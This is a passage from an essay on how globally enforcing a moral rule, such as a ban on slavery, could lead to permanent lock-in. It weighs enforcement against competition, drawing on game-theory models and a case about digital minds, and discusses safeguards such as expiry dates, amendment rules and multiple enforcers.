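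### How enforcing one rule could lead to lock-in

The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. The rule must bind every competitor that could overtake the others by breaking it.
2. Binding them all takes the power to detect and defeat any challenger, indefinitely.
3. Such power can also block changes to the rule and protect the people in charge.
4. Those people will have reasons to use it in this way.

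A coalition can often tolerate exceptions for a few decades. A small island that kept slaves would be a moral disaster for its victims, but it would not threaten the coalition's survival. Exceptions matter more over long periods because growth compounds. In the earlier example, a rival with 1 per cent of the world's resources caught up in about 460 years by growing one percentage point a year faster. If defence is much easier than attack, holders could survive alongside even a very large violator, and the first premise would be false. The coalition would then need universal enforcement only to protect the violator's victims.

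The second premise need not require a world ruler, because several powers of similar strength could enforce a rule together, with none able to dominate the rest. This makes tyranny by one power less likely, but it does not rule out lock-in, because a group can preserve a mistake as firmly as a single ruler can. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that two countries could make a treaty permanent by a method similar to treaty bots, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police machines would obey it.

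Some people doubt that even a world government could permanently contain competition. In his interview with Forethought, Carlsmith describes their view that competition occurs wherever there is variation and selection, including inside a government, so ending it would take "a kind of fractal totalitarianism". He replies that a coalition may need to limit only a few kinds of competition. Existing economies already ban violence between companies but let them compete on price.

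The required power might also be less visible than a police state's. MacAskill points out that a regime able to design its own subjects could give them values that support it. The regime would then not need to watch them, because it would know they would never rebel.

Whether enforcement power can serve other purposes depends on how general it is. Inspectors who can find slaves can't necessarily rig an election. However, a dominant institution has to prevent any rival of similar strength from rising, and in doing so it removes everyone who could force it to change. After that, the rule can change only if the enforcer agrees, perhaps because it is persuaded or accepts a vote. This is weaker than the third premise may suggest, since the enforcer could be willing to agree. But a world power that preferred not to change would have little to fear. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes,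 observes that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its officials could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would endanger the regime.

### Why enforcers might hold on to power

Much historical evidence supports the fourth premise. MacAskill cites the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, in which Pope Innocent III set out to destroy Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Even rulers who aren't cruel may want lasting control, because staying in power helps them protect whatever they value. A democrat who could permanently prevent a fascist takeover might think it reckless not to.

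Moral coalitions may feel this temptation more strongly than most enforcers. Their members think breaking the rule is wrong whatever the benefits, so they are likely to see its repeal as a catastrophe. An enforcer that only wanted wealth, though, might give up its position for enough money.

Finnveden and colleagues give two possible reasons to worry less about lock-in. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, and most people might reach similar conclusions if they thought for long enough. But they also describe how lock-in could happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. A group reluctant to fix its values could begin by making society more stable in other ways. Over hundreds of years, it might become more confident in its values and less likely to depart from them.

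MacAskill calls a faster version of this "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each later period, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk halves with each period, it has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

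The content of a rule can grow in the same way. MacAskill warns that the whole world might at first commit only to minimal moral norms, which then lead to more complete lock-in. This nearly describes a successful moral coalition. He thinks lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely within our lifetimes, but he assumes that artificial general intelligence will arrive and greatly speed up technological change. Readers who doubt that assumption have less reason to worry about the next century, though the premises don't depend on a date.

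### Punishment can uphold any rule

Lock-in is more troubling because punishment can sustain harmful rules as well as good ones. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled "moralistic" strategies, which follow a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. They found that if the penalties are large enough, such a strategy is stable once it is common, whether or not the behaviour it enforces helps the group.

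In a hypothetical group of 20, a custom requires each member to perform an act that takes 10 units from that member and also harms everyone in the group, including the member, by 2. When everyone performs it, each member loses 10 units directly and 40 from the harm of the 20 acts, so each would be 50 units better off if they all stopped.

A member who stops alone saves only 12 units, the 10 plus 2 units of harm. If each of the other 19 then imposes a penalty of 3, the member loses 57 and ends up 45 worse off than by conforming. Staying quiet and refusing to punish saves perhaps 1 unit and brings the same penalty of 57, so everyone could privately hate the custom and still enforce it.

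A lone member deciding whether to follow a custom compares the penalty for breaking it with what breaking it would save, and gives little weight to the benefit to the group. A good custom and a bad one can therefore be equally stable if breaking them saves the same amount. Punishing non-punishers turns a weak custom into a lasting one, so the best solution to a coalition's free-rider problem also preserves its mistakes. Without such punishment, according to Henrich and Boyd (2001), punishers may become more common at first if they gain more from punishing than they lose by it, but they cannot exceed a modest share of the group. By contrast, in the model by Sigmund and colleagues discussed earlier, a fund that fined those who didn't pay into it attracted nearly the whole population.

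A more recent model supports a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, a norm's evolution depends on individuals having to give something up to follow it, not on whether the group benefits. Harmful norms are therefore as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. The article gives honour killing and wasteful gift-giving as examples of harmful norms.

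People in a laboratory also used punishment to support a harmful norm. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the usual public goods game so that a contribution lost money for both the contributor and the group, which made contributing nothing the sensible choice for everyone. As an illustration, if each unit contributed paid 0.2 units to each of four players, the contributor would lose 0.8 and the group as a whole would lose 0.2.

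When players could punish one another, they contributed more, and their groups earned less. In a second experiment, a majority judged contributing nothing to be socially inappropriate, whether or not punishment was available, even though it was best for the group. They may have applied a rule from ordinary life, where contributing to a shared project usually helps, to a setting where it did harm. A coalition that enforces an old rule after circumstances have changed could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

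Competition between groups can correct such errors, but a coalition that enforces its rule on everyone, like a bad singleton, has no outside group to overtake it. Competition never reliably corrected moral errors, since many slaveholding societies were strong, but it would have worked against customs that made everyone poorer.

### What unrestrained competition could lock in

Even without a universal enforcer, competition could lock in the future, and Assadi describes two ways this could happen. First, if technology stopped advancing, the practices that were most advantageous then could remain so indefinitely. At present, new technologies arrive so quickly that selection has little time to spread the most competitive practices before conditions change. Second, competition could change what agents value. Even if they later stopped competing and chose their future, they would choose with values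 that competition had given them.

Assadi's most extreme example, taken from Bostrom, involves digital minds that can be copied and modified. If consciousness didn't help them compete for work, they might gradually stop being conscious. A future full of minds that worked but experienced nothing would count against leaving competition unrestrained.

Conquest might also stop without anyone agreeing to stop it. MacAskill points out that if star systems are as easy to defend as some expect, how they are first divided could matter forever. If the first to reach a system could keep it, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would keep nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was rich at the time. He estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small craft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too, so the decisive period could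 be short. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups leave in different directions and this makes global coordination permanently impossible.

Finnveden and colleagues also make a more general argument. If society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of having entered one is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. A coalition that refuses to make anything permanent may therefore leave the decision to someone with fewer doubts. They suggest that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in, and that it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

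### What competition might preserve

Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, where he asked what would happen to human values if very many AI systems competed with one another. He used plankton to question the common fear that competition would turn all the systems into identical maximisers of power. Plankton remain extremely diverse even though they compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate niches. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

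Millidge also thinks that competition produced many of the values people want to protect. Groups whose members cooperate tend to beat lone individuals, so kindness and friendship have competitive uses. Anger helps people punish those who cheat. He expects similar values to emerge among AI systems under certain conditions:

- many agents have roughly equal power;
- they can gain by trading with one another;
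- they remember how others behaved and can communicate well;
- cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it;
- they can't calculate the best moment to betray each other, and rely on simple rules such as "don't steal".

These conditions are demanding, and Millidge himself doubts some of them. Systems that could read one another's thoughts might have no use for honesty as a value, because nobody could lie. Systems that could merge might form larger and larger minds until only one remained. He describes a singleton as a fixed point from which there is no way back, so a competitive world may drift towards one, in which case competition only postpones lock-in.

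His account also explains cooperation only among agents that have something to offer each other, which leaves out the weak. Slaveholders traded honestly and kept their promises with one another while denying everything to their slaves. A commenter on the published talk made a related point. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but the commenter did not care about them for their own sake and thought a world containing only companies would be dead.

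Carlsmith objects to trusting competition because a process that produces something valuable can go on to destroy it. In his example, small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish that eat the middle-sized ones. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process produced them and still want it to stop. He doesn't think greater intelligence would solve this, even if there are moral truths that intelligent minds tend to discover. If ignoring one of those truths made an agent more powerful, enough selection would produce agents that ignored it.

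### Weighing control against competition

Bostrom lists several drawbacks of a singleton besides the lack of neighbours to correct it. A singleton that goes bad harms a whole civilisation, while a bad state harms only part of one. Some singletons would also need extra layers of bureaucracy, which could use up more resources than coordination saves. He also notes that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. A good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping many different societies within it.

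The loss of competition could also weaken the enforcer. Assadi mentions Hanson's worry about "rot", the tendency of companies, legal systems and software to work less well as they age. Competitors normally replace a decaying organisation, but a world government would have none. A rule it enforced could then end in disorder at a time nobody had chosen.

In his interview with Forethought, Carlsmith says good futures may require substantial limits on competition. But he doesn't want to preserve present-day morality, because he considers it incoherent and thinks the world falls far short even of its own standards. Civilisation still has a lot to learn, including things that would make people today uncomfortable, and so far it has learned partly through competition from below. A ban on all competition would protect whoever was in charge from pressure and criticism. He therefore favours limiting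 particular kinds of competition while leaving room for deep change.

Carlsmith also questions whether lasting agreements will be available when people need them. Writers about the distant future often assume that agreements can hold even while technology is still changing quickly, which he considers a substantial assumption. If it is false, a coalition that tries to fix a rule now may introduce surveillance and still fail to make the rule last.

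Assadi concludes that if competition shapes history as strongly as people who fear an unchosen future assume, deliberate attempts to prevent such a future may achieve little, while a push for world government would raise the risk of tyranny. He suggests that promoting coordination among many states may be more promising. His argument applies less strongly to a coalition with a narrow rule than to one that wants to settle the whole future, because a coalition can enforce a narrow rule without controlling much else.

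### A ban on slavery and new kinds of mind

Even a narrow rule can become a problem when the world changes. Suppose a coalition bans slavery everywhere and gives an enforcer the power to maintain the ban indefinitely. Everyone who could be enslaved at the time is human, so the treaty says that nobody may own a human being. A century later, companies run a trillion digital minds that work without pay and cannot leave, and the treaty does not cover them.

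Whether this is slavery depends partly on whether the digital minds are conscious. Carlsmith thinks digital consciousness is possible in principle, and his argument begins with an imaginary person whose brain turns out to be a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same program would behave identically and conclude by the same steps that it was conscious, because no part of the program detects which metal it runs on. Carlsmith is convinced that if the gold brain were conscious, the silver one would be too.

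The argument is less secure for human brains, which may not be computers in this sense. Living cells depend on particular molecules, and it may be impossible to replace them with electronic parts and keep everything else working. Some people also object that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, so a simulated brain might not feel anything. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously but doesn't think they show that only biological minds can be conscious. The scale of future computing makes the question urgent. He estimates that one advanced AI chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain, and expects biological brains eventually to do only a very small share of a civilisation's computing.

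The enforcer could be wrong in either direction. If it reads the treaty narrowly and the digital minds matter as much as humans, the coalition is protecting slavery, because its forces would stop anyone who tried to free them. Even if the chance that they matter this much is only 10 per cent, the expected number of slaves is 100 billion. If the enforcer reads the treaty broadly and the machines feel nothing, people lose the use of a trillion tools and no one benefits.

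The institution could ask its founders by consulting a stored mind that had learned their views. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But Madison owned slaves, and later judges who consulted a perfect record of his views would have found his errors in it too. Founders who had never met a digital mind might be just as unreliable about this case, even if the institution reported their opinion honestly.

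### Five safeguards and how they could fail

A coalition could enforce a short list of prohibitions instead of a full moral code. This leaves people free to disagree about everything else and gives the coalition fewer chances to be wrong. If each rule had an independent 5 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, a list of three would have a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a code of fifty would have a 92 per cent chance. But a short list still needs interpretation, as the slavery ban does, and an ambitious enforcer can stretch it. Enforcing three rules also takes almost as much power as enforcing fifty, because the enforcer must be able to defeat any challenger in both cases.

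Another option is an expiry date. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. If the slavery treaty lapsed every 50 years, its members would have to discuss digital minds by the next renewal. However, a violator that expected the treaty to lapse could prepare in secret and wait. Members might also fail to agree on a replacement, as the United States and Russia did when New START expired. A coalition could reduce these risks by letting only the enforcer's powers expire and keeping the prohibition in force. The enforcer could still reach escape velocity by using each term to secure the next.

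Amendment rules let members correct a treaty without letting it lapse. If amendments are too easy, competitors that would profit from slavery can vote to allow it, and if they are too hard, the narrow reading stays. Digital minds make this balance much harder to strike, because denying them the vote leaves those with the most at stake without a say, while granting it may let whoever creates them choose how they vote. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds of the votes and 70 of 100 voters support it. An opponent could block it by creating six new voters who oppose it. If only 60 supported it, its backers could pass it by creating 20 who support it. The coalition would have to control who may create voters, which is itself a dangerous power.

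Several independent enforcers would be harder to corrupt than one. Suppose there are five, any three can overrule the others, and each has a 10 per cent chance of trying to abuse its position. If these chances are independent, the probability that three or more will try is less than 1 per cent. But independence would be hard to achieve. If all five relied on copies of the same AI system, one flaw could affect them all and bring the probability back to 10 per cent. They might also share an interest. If three of the five had economies that ran on digital labour, they could agree on the narrow reading without conspiring. Enforcers that did remain independent might each leave punishment to the others, or they might fight one another.

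A right to live apart would let people see how other ways of living turn out. One community could free its digital minds, and others could see whether its economy collapsed. This resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton keep different societies within it. But a community of slaveholders would claim the same right, so the right can't exempt anyone from the ban, and it has to let individuals leave as well as groups. A digital mind can't leave on its own if its owner controls the only computer it runs on, so someone would have to inspect that computer. A separate community could also grow into the kind of rival the coalition was formed to restrain. The coalition would then have to limit the community's growth or keep it within reach, and either would make the right less valuable.

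These safeguards may work better if the coalition makes the ban very hard to repeal but lets a simple majority extend it to new kinds of mind, much as members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits without a new treaty. Members could then not bring back slavery by a narrow vote, and the founders' ignorance would not exclude anyone permanently. But a mistaken extension would be as hard to reverse as a correct one, so members could make each extension provisional for its first few decades.

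The coalition could also ban the creation of disputed minds until it had decided how to treat them. This would prevent a trillion possible slaves from existing in the meantime. But it would put everyone who obeyed it at a disadvantage, so the coalition would have to enforce this ban too. If the coalition never reached a decision, the temporary ban would permanently exclude minds that might have had good lives.
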